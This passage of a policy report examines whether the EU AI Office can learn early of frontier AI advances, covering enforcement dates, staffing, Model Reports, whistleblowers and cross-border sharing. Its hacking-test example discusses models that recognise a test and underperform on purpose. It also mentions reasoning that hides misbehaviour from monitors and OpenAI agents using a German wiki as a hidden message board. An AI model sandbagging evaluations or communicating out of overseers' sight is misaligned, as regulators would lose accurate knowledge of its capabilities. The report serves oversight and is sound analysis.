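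Most of the scenario's authors expected these events somewhat later than 2027 even when they published it, and they have revised their dates since. In late 2025, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In spring 2026, he brought forward his estimate for an AI that could take over all of a company's programming to about mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland expected this around mid-2030. Slower forecasts put full automation of AI research around 2040 or later.

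The table compares these dates with the date the powers start and with a hypothetical case that opens in December 2026 and lasts as long as the one against X.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Time since the powers began | Would the case be over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over programming | March 2027 | 7 months | No |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over AI research | August 2027 | 1 year | No |
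| Kokotajlo, spring 2026: AI takes over programming | About mid-2028 | Almost 2 years | No, by about half a year |
| Lifland, spring 2026: AI takes over programming | About mid-2030 | Almost 4 years | Yes |
| Slower forecasts: AI takes over AI research | Around 2040 or later | More than 13 years | Yes |

On every forecast, the powers arrive before the main acceleration, but on the fastest forecasts the first fine would come after it. A company that expected AI to transform its business by 2028 might not care much about being fined 3 per cent of its turnover at the end of that year.

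The last of the Act's three dates is 2 August 2027, when the rules start to apply to models that were on the market before August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes this as a general grace period for such models. The date falls in the same month in which AI takes over AI research in the scenario, but the overlap should matter little because companies have long since replaced the models of mid-2025 at the frontier. A company could still try to claim the grace period for a much newer product built on an old pre-training run, since the Commission counts the two as one model.

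For early warning, how quickly the Commission gets answers matters more than how quickly it can impose fines. It sent its first requests on 24 August, and Virkkunen was assessing the replies by 9 October, according to Dunya News, so the first replies took less than seven weeks. That is shorter than METR's two-month gap between internal and public models, so the Office could learn about a new model before its release if it sent a request on the day the company's staff began using it. But no rule requires the company to tell the Office when its staff start using a new model.

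## Can the AI Office make sense of what it receives?

Quick answers help only if someone at the AI Office can judge them. The Office has just over 40 people in its AI safety unit and can consult a panel of 60 outside experts. That is probably enough to read the leading companies' reports carefully, but not to repeat many of the tests in them. The public has little evidence of how well the staff read these reports.

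### Reading one test result

A test can make a model look weaker than it is. The testers may not have brought out its full ability, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. An apparent trend across successive models may be due to chance or to a change in how the company ran the test.

Suppose a company writes in its Model Report that its new model broke into 36 of 200 simulated computer networks, or 18 per cent. Its previous model broke into 30, or 15 per cent. The next systemic risk tier starts at 80 networks, or 40 per cent. The company concludes that the new model is well short of that tier and barely better at hacking than the previous one. It attaches five random samples, as the Code requires.

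| Sample | What happened | What a reader should ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model found a software flaw and broke in | Was the solution online, where the model could have seen it in training? |
| 2 | The model obtained a password but hit the limit of 100 steps before using it | What is the score with 1,000 steps? |
| 3 | A scanning tool returned the same error each time, and the model gave up | How many runs had this fault? |
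| 4 | The model refused to attack the network | Why didn't the company test a version without refusals? |
| 5 | The model wrote that the network looked like an exercise, then gave a wrong answer after a few steps | Does it do better when the network looks real? |

None of the four failures shows that the model lacks the skill. The model failed on 164 networks and needed 44 more successes to reach the tier, so the company's conclusion is wrong if better conditions would have turned 27 per cent of those failures into successes.

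The samples don't show how common each problem is. With one refusal in five samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from 0.5 to 72 per cent. The reader needs counts from all 200 runs, which the company can probably get by searching its logs.

Sample 5 is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have been stuck or may have underperformed on purpose. The model's written reasoning helps only if it includes what influences the model, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of its Astra model revealed less about misbehaviour than before. The Office could also train the model briefly on similar tasks and test it again, but it would need the model's parameters or the company's help. If a little training lifts the score from 18 to 50 per cent, the model probably had most of the skill already.

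The trend is doubtful too. With 200 runs per model, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the measured gain of 3 points is consistent with anything from a decline of about 4 points to a rise of about 10. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs. The comparison would also mean little if the company had allowed the old model 500 steps and the new one only 100.

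A reader can ask most of these questions without touching the model, but is unlikely to think of them without having run such tests.

### Staff and money

In a parliamentary reply in mid-2026, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits the hacking test above. It is less useful for assessing a new scaling law or architecture, which someone who has trained large models could judge better.

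The unit's 40 people can read a fair amount of what companies send. Suppose a Model Report covers 40 evaluations with five samples each, and each sample takes an hour to study. One person would need five weeks to study all 200 samples. If ten companies each sent three reports or updates a year, studying the samples would take about four people full time. With 50 companies, it would take almost half the unit. The workload therefore depends heavily on whether the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold before many more companies pass it.

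Staff could have an AI model read the samples first, but the best models for the job belong to the companies whose reports staff are checking. Running a freely downloadable model on the Commission's computers would avoid sending one company's secrets to another, though it might miss more.

Following up takes much longer than reading. Rein of METR needed three weeks to test only part of Anthropic's internal defences. The AI Office was still building the technical know-how for enforcement in September 2026, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newspaper also found that tight budgets and staffing had hampered enforcement of the AI Act in general.

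Pour Demain, a think tank, concluded that the Office's planned staffing and budget looked too small. Christoph reports that it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit in mid-2026, although the gap may be smaller because staff elsewhere in the Office also work on these models. An undated opinion article in European Business Review called for more than 200 people in two of the Office's units, and said Virkkunen had promised that number for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act.

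If the faster forecasts are right, 2030 is late. A supervisory staff that grew steadily from 40 to 160 would have about 100 people in mid-2028, when Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to take over all of a company's programming.

The Commission is hiring, but not only for this work. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the Office planned to recruit 53 more people to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems. Christoph warns that the Office's new responsibility for certain AI systems further strains its resources. In August 2026, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had advertised 40 contract positions in two of the Office's units.

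The Office also has help from outside the unit. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that the Office is part of, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. In the summer of 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate's job includes supporting model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

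For larger tasks, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. This is the best answer to the complaint about staffing, because the Office needs a specialist in biological weapons only for some evaluations. But Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Code also requires companies to use such evaluators, so the Office competes with the companies for the same people. Anyone who has just tested a model for its maker is a poor choice to check that maker's report. The Office's own staff must also know enough to set the experts' task and notice a weak evaluation.

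Pour Demain was also among the organisations behind the November 2026 open letter on enforcement. According to Uuk, the organisations ask in the letter for more capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. A careful reader can spot a badly designed test, but is much less likely to notice that a company reported 18 per cent when its logs show 30 without inspecting the logs or repeating the test.

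### Britain's institute and the companies' own teams

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started with £100 million ($135 million), compared with €46.5 million ($55 million) for the AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. These sums are not current budgets, and they probably understate the difference in money for testing, because the AI Office also has to promote AI innovation across Europe. The British government freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, and at least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

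The British institute responded to Mythos by publishing extensive tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days, and the British government followed with a letter to business leaders. The EU spent months seeking access to the same model. However, Farrell notes in an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* that the institute depends on companies' goodwill, and recommends combining British-style expertise with the EU's legal powers.

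The Commission has been able to demand access since August 2026, so the lack of a legal right no longer explains any delay. Even if it got access to the next such model on the day it asked, it would still need people who could start testing that week.

The companies' own safety staff have advantages that don't depend on their number. They can work with a model for months before release, rerun a failed test the same afternoon and ask the people who trained the model why it behaves oddly. They also know which results the company left out of the report. The AI Office staff's one advantage is that they can compare reports from several companies. If four companies gave their models 1,000 steps in a hacking test and a fifth allowed only 100, the Office could notice this more easily than anyone at the fifth company.

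### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. This rule protects their independence but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

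The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90 of the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

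An alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and require changes, but the Commission does not have to do any of these. An alert can also lead it to classify a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk.

The panel would find it harder to issue an alert about the automation of AI research. Suppose its members learned that a new model had doubled the speed of a company's research. Faster research is not in itself a concrete risk to the EU, so they would have to explain what harm it might lead to, such as a loss of control over the model's successors. They would also need evidence, and most members have no access to companies' confidential reports.

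In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

Since then, the panel has mainly given advice. After its special meeting of 9 October 2026, which Virkkunen attended, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The same account shows that the Office asked both companies further questions after its first requests in August.

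For now, the panel may be most useful for contributing questions. An expert who has studied how models escape from tests knows what a company might leave out, and can suggest a question without seeing any secrets. But members have other jobs, and the panel first met in person only on 23 November. Members were then still working out the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, loss of control and several kinds of misuse.

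Abate, the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is also on the European Commission's list of panel members. This is awkward because the panel is supposed to be able to warn the Office about things its own advisers have missed, although one vote in 60 is unlikely to decide whether the panel issues a warning.

### What would show that the Office had understood a report?

The most convincing evidence that the AI Office can make sense of what it receives would be a case in which its staff found an error in a Model Report and the company then corrected it. The Office could describe such a case without naming the company. It might write, for instance, that a developer repaired a broken tool after staff asked about it, and that the model's score on a hacking test then rose from 18 to 35 per cent. It could also publish how many reports it received each year, how many led to further questions and how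 often the answers changed a company's conclusion.

Another way to find out would be to give staff a mock Model Report with ten planted faults, such as a hidden step limit or a comparison between two tests run differently. If they found nine, outsiders would have some reason to trust their reading of real reports. If they found only three, the Commission could use the seven they missed to decide what expertise to hire.

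No evidence of this kind appears to be public. There are some signs that staff read other documents carefully. In July 2026 they questioned the clauses in some Frameworks that let a company take more risk because of a competitor. They also reportedly found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered after the break-ins were insufficient. They later asked a good question about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, but a panel member may have suggested it, and anyone who had read OpenAI's published evaluations of Astra could have asked it.

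The European Commission's study of how companies should assign responsibility for risk combines a close legal analysis of the Code with comparisons to other safety-critical industries. It shows a thorough understanding of what companies must write, but does not assess any company's documents.

The AI Office's survey of technological developments, which covers the automation of AI research, is closer to what forecasters would want. Member states discussed it two days after the Advisory Forum did, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). But the Commission's accounts of both meetings list the survey's topics without its findings. If the Office published a version without trade secrets, researchers could see what the Office had overlooked and, a year later, check any predictions in it.

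## Can employees tell the AI Office what their employer does not?

People who work for or with an AI company can report it anonymously to the AI Office through an online whistleblower tool. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected many of them against retaliation. But this protection is for people who report breaches, and a fast gain in capability is not in itself a breach.

### The whistleblower tool

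The AI Office opened its whistleblowing tool on 24 November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that helps insiders find lawyers, had given the Office some advice on the tool's policies. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the tool the world's first specialised channel for AI whistleblowers.

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can contact the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. They can then answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox, still anonymously. A tip about a training run would usually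 need such follow-up, for instance to establish which model version the person means.

The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It should explain its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. AIWI thinks the rules are good as written but cannot verify how they work in practice.

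Encryption can't protect a whistleblower's identity if only eight people at the company know the reported fact. The Office could make the source harder to identify by putting the same question to several companies, or by asking one company for a whole class of documents.

The tool accepts reports of possible breaches of the AI Act and, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, reports on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The law therefore does not protect people for every kind of report the tool accepts.

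The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on use of the tool. *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a blog post by the training company AI CERTs, found none in early 2026. It reports that a similar tool for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024, the year it opened. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on whistleblower reports, but only on those their own authorities receive.

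### What the law protects

Article 87 of the AI Act (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to people who report infringements of the Act. According to the Commission, this protection began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the Act as a product safety law. Before then, anyone who did not want to rely on that argument had only the AI Office's promise of confidentiality.

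To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the Directive covers it, but they don't have to prove a breach. They may report to an authority without telling their employer first. Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

The employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise punish an employee for the report. Suppose a researcher reports a breach in March and the company demotes them in May. In court, the researcher has to show only that they made the report and were demoted. The company must then prove that it had a justified reason for the demotion.

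Employees cannot sign these rights away. Neither a confidentiality agreement nor trade secret law makes them liable for a report if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The agreement still covers everything else, so a researcher who reports that a company withheld test results could attach those results but would struggle to justify attaching the model's source code. The Directive also does not excuse someone who commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the evidence. It leaves the rules on classified information and lawyers' confidentiality in place, and requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, whether to an authority, to their employer or in public.

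Going to the press is riskier. The Directive protects people who disclose a breach publicly if they first reported it to an authority and the authority took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. Some countries have separate laws that protect people who speak to journalists.

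The time limits for going public refer to reports to national authorities, so it is unclear whether a whistleblower who went public after three months without a response from the AI Office would be protected. A cautious whistleblower might report to a national authority too. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide for AI whistleblowers before August 2026, also expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. The Directive takes effect through each country's own law, and their guide cites a 2024 Commission report that found several of these laws inadequate in their scope and their rules on retaliation.

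### How far the protection reaches

A researcher in a company's Paris office with a French contract has all of these protections, and keeps them after leaving the company. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop a justified report. The protections are less certain if the researcher has an American contract. Koivula and Koch think the Directive still covers someone based in the EU, while AIWI mentions only people whose contracts fall under EU law. The bigger problem may be that the researcher knows too little, because a company that builds its newest models in California might not show them to its Paris staff.

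An employee in San Francisco with no EU contract is more likely to know about those models and has much less protection. They can use the tool, but the AI Office cannot protect them from retaliation. An employer that identified them could dismiss them or try to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and they would have to rely on American law.

California law mainly protects employees who report breaches of American law to American authorities. METR (2026) explains that it covers all employees in the state who report breaches of SB 53, California's AI safety law, or of other state and federal statutes. The EU AI Act is not one of these. If facts that show a breach of the AI Act also show a breach of SB 53, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk, the employee could report them to California's Attorney General with legal protection. SB 53 also bans contracts that suppress protected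 disclosures.

California goes further than the Directive for employees who assess or manage risk. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if their employer has broken no law, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Ball asked for in 2024. The US Securities and Exchange Commission may also protect insiders if the company materially misled its shareholders. That protection requires a separate procedure, but AIWI notes that reporting to the AI Office does not automatically rule it out.

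A contractor who evaluates models may know which test results a company would prefer to leave out. If the contractor works in Berlin under a German contract, the Directive applies whether they are self-employed or work for an evaluation firm. Under the Directive, retaliation includes ending a service contract early and blacklisting someone across an industry. The Directive also limits confidentiality agreements for contractors as it does for employees. But the company can hire someone else for the next model. If the contractor sued, the company would have to justify that choice, though it could point to price or expertise.

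The same contractor in California would probably have less protection than the employee, because the state's rules cover employees, according to METR. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. It would protect reports of illegal conduct and of failures to respond to serious dangers from AI.

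### The promise in the Code

The Code offers some protection wherever a person works. Under Measure 8.3, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance on its website. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true.

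The measure is broader than the Directive in one respect, because the information only has to concern a systemic risk, not a breach. It would also cover the employee in San Francisco. However, the Code lists both practices only as "examples of indicators", so a company could argue that its culture was healthy in other ways. The measure also gives a dismissed employee no right to compensation, though they could tell the AI Office, which could treat the dismissal as evidence that the company was not following the Code. It is unclear whether the measure covers someone who goes to a newspaper, because it refers to people "publishing or providing" information to authorities.

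The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025, although it had described three channels for staff to raise safety concerns and planned to publish more. Anthropic had renounced non-disparagement clauses, which stop departing staff from criticising the company, in July 2024, according to the Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

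### What an insider could add about capabilities

An insider could tell the AI Office things that no scheduled document has to contain, such as the day staff began using a new model or how much faster the company's research has become. But a company can double the speed of its research without breaking any rule, so an insider who reports a speedup has to connect it to one of the company's duties to be sure of legal protection.

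| What the insider knows | Relevant duty | Strength of the connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company expects a training run to pass 10^25 operations and has missed the two-week deadline to notify the Commission | Article 52 | Strong, even if the company has not signed the Code |
| The Model Report leaves out a test on which the model did much better at hacking | Article 55 and the Code's rules on test results | Strong, if the result matters for systemic risk |
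| The report does not mention a new architecture that made the model far more capable | Article 55 and Measure 7.5 | Moderate, because the company judges what is material |
| Further training has made a released model much stronger, and the company has offered this version to customers without updating its report | Article 55 and Measure 7.6 | Strong, because the company must finish the update before it offers the changed model |
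| The company told the Office that AI writes 20 per cent of its research code, but its own figure is 70 per cent | The duty not to mislead the Commission when it requests information | Strong, because the Office can check the figure |
| A model that the company will never release now does most of its research | Disputed | Weak |

Three of these rows rely partly on the Code. Since the Code is voluntary, breaking one of its measures does not automatically break the AI Act. An insider who reports a gap in a Model Report should therefore explain why the gap means the company failed to assess or reduce a risk as Article 55 requires. The Directive helps a little, because it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording.

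The dispute over internal deployment affects the insider in the last row. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports on risks that arise only from internal use. The insider needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does, and some lawyers' view that the AI Act covers internal models would support that belief, though a court might still disagree. The AI Office could accept the report anyway, but the insider's main protection would be anonymity.

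The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so an insider can report one before the company breaks the law. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 September, and a researcher sees in July that the draft Model Report omits the model's best hacking results. The researcher can report this immediately. The Office might not give the researcher feedback until October, but it could demand the results from the company before the release.

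Insiders could also have told the Office about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, since some employees reportedly knew about it weeks before the public did. They could have used the tool in August 2026, when the new protection already applied to people with EU contracts. It is not public whether anyone did. Naming the breach would have been hard, because the incident did not clearly fit any of the Code's reporting deadlines.

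An insider may see only part of a project or misunderstand a test. The Office can check a tip with a formal request for information, which works best if the tip identifies a particular document or number. A warning that progress is "accelerating" would give the Office little to ask for.

### Complaints from companies that use the models

Companies that build AI systems on another company's model have a separate channel under Article 89(2) of the AI Act. They can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties on systemic risk. In its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks for a signed form that gives reasons for the complaint and enough information to assess it. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones.

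These companies might notice that an update has made a model much better at finding software flaws, or that the provider's documentation no longer matches what the model can do. But they usually see a model only when its provider releases it, and the channel covers only models already on the EU market. They may also hesitate to complain about a supplier whose model they need.

Ordinary users and campaign groups cannot use this channel. They can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain about certain AI systems, but it excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55. A campaign group that suspected a company of leaving test results out of a Model Report would have to write to the AI Office informally or find an insider willing to report it.

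## Does the information reach the United States, Britain and other governments?

The AI Office can share a company's confidential documents with a regulator outside the EU only under an agreement that keeps them confidential. Other governments therefore depend mostly on the companies for information, and American companies can brief their own government before they tell the EU. In 2026, the US government had access to Anthropic's Mythos model months before an EU agency could use it. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government first about weaknesses in widely used encryption.

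### What Article 78 allows

Article 78(5) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and must respect international and trade agreements, and an arrangement between the other country and the Commission or member state must guarantee adequate confidentiality. The Commission "may" share a document when these conditions are met, but no foreign regulator has a right to one.

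The article does not name any partner countries. It is unclear whether the Commission has a suitable arrangement with the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan or any other country. An arrangement made for another field would work only if its terms also covered documents about AI models.

The bodies with the most use for a Model Report may not count as regulatory authorities. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency. The AI Office could interpret the term to include any public body with an official role in AI safety, but a company could reasonably object to the exchange.

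Member states have the same power to share information, but they have less to share because Model Reports go only to the AI Office. A national authority that received a serious incident report could send it to a British regulator if its government had an arrangement with Britain.

The Commission may find it easier to send other governments warnings than documents. Article 78(4), in *AI Act Documents*, preserves the Commission's existing rights to issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation", and does not require a confidentiality arrangement. "Cross-border" might refer only to borders within the EU. If it also covers countries outside the EU, the Commission could warn the US government that a new model makes attacks on power grids much easier, though it would still have to leave out the company's secrets.

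All these limits bind officials, so a company can still choose to send its own Model Report to Brussels, Washington and London.

### Networks, joint tests and publications

The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to Christoph, the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation standards. Article 78 still binds AI Office staff, so they can discuss how to run a hacking test with other members but can't share a company's results.

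Shared methods could still make each government's information more useful. Suppose the AI Office and the British institute agree on a standard hacking test with a limit of 1,000 steps. If the institute publishes a score of 40 per cent for a model and its maker reports 18 per cent to the AI Office for the same test, the Office can ask the company to explain the difference. Christoph also suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on the information the EU collects if it is useful and portable.

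Governments can also test a model together. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 joint report by the American and British institutes, which assessed models before their public release. Governments that produce their own results this way don't need another government's confidential file, but they do need access to the model, which the company can refuse unless a law requires it. According to the paper, neither institute had a mechanism in 2025 for tracking models that companies used only internally.

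| Route | What it can carry | Can a confidential Model Report go this way? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company sends it | Anything the company chooses and the law allows | Yes |
| Exchange under Article 78(5) | Confidential documents and test results | Yes, with a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
| Warning by the Commission | The nature and urgency of a danger | No, but its general conclusion might |
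| International Network | Test methods and documentation standards | Not through membership alone |
| Joint testing | The testers' own results | Not without the company's consent or an Article 78(5) exchange |
| Publication | Findings without trade secrets | No |

The Commission is also preparing to cooperate on access to the models themselves. In July 2026, Virkkunen announced a "European Blueprint for structured access" to advanced models in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The blueprint is meant to help AI providers and European organisations decide who gets access and on what terms, and to serve as a basis for alignment with international partners. Virkkunen also promised a secure platform for testing models' cyber abilities by the end of 2026.

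### Who got access to Mythos, and when?

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government was one of these organisations, so it had access by 19 June 2026 at the latest. Britain's AI Security Institute must have had access much sooner, because it published its tests within six days of the model's announcement.

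The EU waited until September, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to a later version, Mythos 5, after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), so reaching an agreement took roughly two months and carrying it out took another three.

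The US government caused at least some of the second delay. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Some early users of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access, but Constantin reports that the order cut off ENISA. This probably means ENISA lost the access it had been promised. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) treats September as the date ENISA gained access, three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners.

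By 10 September ENISA was testing the model, but Anthropic already had a newer version, 5.1, that the agency could not use. ENISA's access began 39 days after the Commission gained the power to demand access to models. That power may have helped ENISA get access, but Anthropic had agreed to provide it long before.

With access to Mythos, ENISA can search European software for flaws and have them repaired. The AI Office could learn from a Model Report how good the model is at finding flaws, but could not use the report to find them. The AI Office might also have received a report on Mythos 5 while ENISA was still waiting for the model. If Anthropic's selected partners included European customers, the June release probably placed the model on the EU market and made the report due.

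Another order from Washington like the one of June 2026 could create a harder problem. The Commission might demand access to a model for an evaluation while American law forbade the company to give foreigners access. The Code's allowance for national security redactions covers only documents, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model. The company would have to persuade the Commission or Washington to give way, or disobey one of them.

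### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't calculate how long the US government knew before the public did.

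The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in current use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say it does not share the weaknesses they disclosed.

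Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives no date for the classified briefing. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it.

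It is not clear whether anyone told an EU body before the public announcement. The companies' statement mentions only the US government. On 3 December, the Commission's spokesperson said that it shared the NSA's concerns and wanted the EU to adopt its planned Quantum Act quickly (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν*). The Commission could have reacted this way if it had read the American warning the day before, or if it had known for weeks and could not say so. Individual member states may have had their own intelligence briefings. Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, reported on 4 December that German cybersecurity authorities did not rule out bringing forward their deadlines for the switch.

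The Code gave the companies no clear duty to tell the AI Office straight away. The models were unreleased, so no Model Report was due, and a discovery that nobody has used to cause harm is not a serious incident. The discovery might have required the companies to update their Frameworks, but the Code sets no fixed deadline for doing so.

The Office should learn more when the companies release these models, because a Model Report must include test results that matter for the risk of cyberattacks. The companies could withhold the details if American national security law required it, for example through a legal order to keep the results secret. An agreement with officials on what to disclose would probably not be enough. The Office could also send a formal request now that the existence of the weaknesses is public, but the same law might prevent the companies from answering fully.

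If the EU heard late, it may have lost little on this occasion. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. But Britain, which had a confidential briefing, has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse insisted that the existing timetable was not optional. The EU also has a target of 2030 for critical infrastructure. A delay would matter more if criminals could exploit a weakness within days, because a government that heard a week late might have no time to protect its hospitals and banks.

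### Should governments share more?

The argument for telling the home government first is speed. Clymer and colleagues want AI developers to inform their home governments rapidly when AI-accelerated research produces a capability that creates or increases a potentially catastrophic risk. This would include what companies observe in models they use only internally. Developers should be doing this by the time AI agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power leading developers then use for training.

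Clymer and colleagues worry about "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and governments fall behind the technology. After a company discloses a capability, governments have only until it spreads to dangerous users to prepare. Clymer and colleagues therefore also want governments to have legal powers to intervene quickly. The US government showed in June that it could make Anthropic suspend access to a model. The EU can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it would struggle to stop a training run in California.

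Defence, however, requires more than one well-informed government. If a model can break the encryption that a Spanish hospital uses, somebody in Spain has to replace that encryption, however quickly Washington acts. Clymer and colleagues warn that recognising a threat late means missing opportunities for international coordination. Their 20-person workshop led to a paper by researchers at Western and Chinese institutions. If every developer followed their recommendation but governments shared nothing, each government would know about the models developed in its own country, and a country without a leading developer would learn nothing from Washington or Beijing.

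A home government may also have reasons to keep the information from other governments. Its intelligence services could use an unrepaired weakness in encryption to read other countries' messages, and its economic officials may want to protect a national champion from foreign regulators. Kokotajlo fears that a few executives and White House officials would manage advanced AI in secret, and his concern applies to a system in which companies brief only the US government.

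Trade secrets, the usual argument against wider exchange, are a stronger reason to avoid publication than to keep a document from another regulator. A post on Oxford Law Blogs criticised the AI Act for failing to separate public disclosure from confidential disclosure to authorities, who have strict legal duties to protect what they receive. Those duties would also have to apply in the second country. For example, a Model Report from Mistral, a French company, might describe a training method that its American competitors lack. Mistral would want to know which US officials could read the report and whether they could use it for anything except AI safety.

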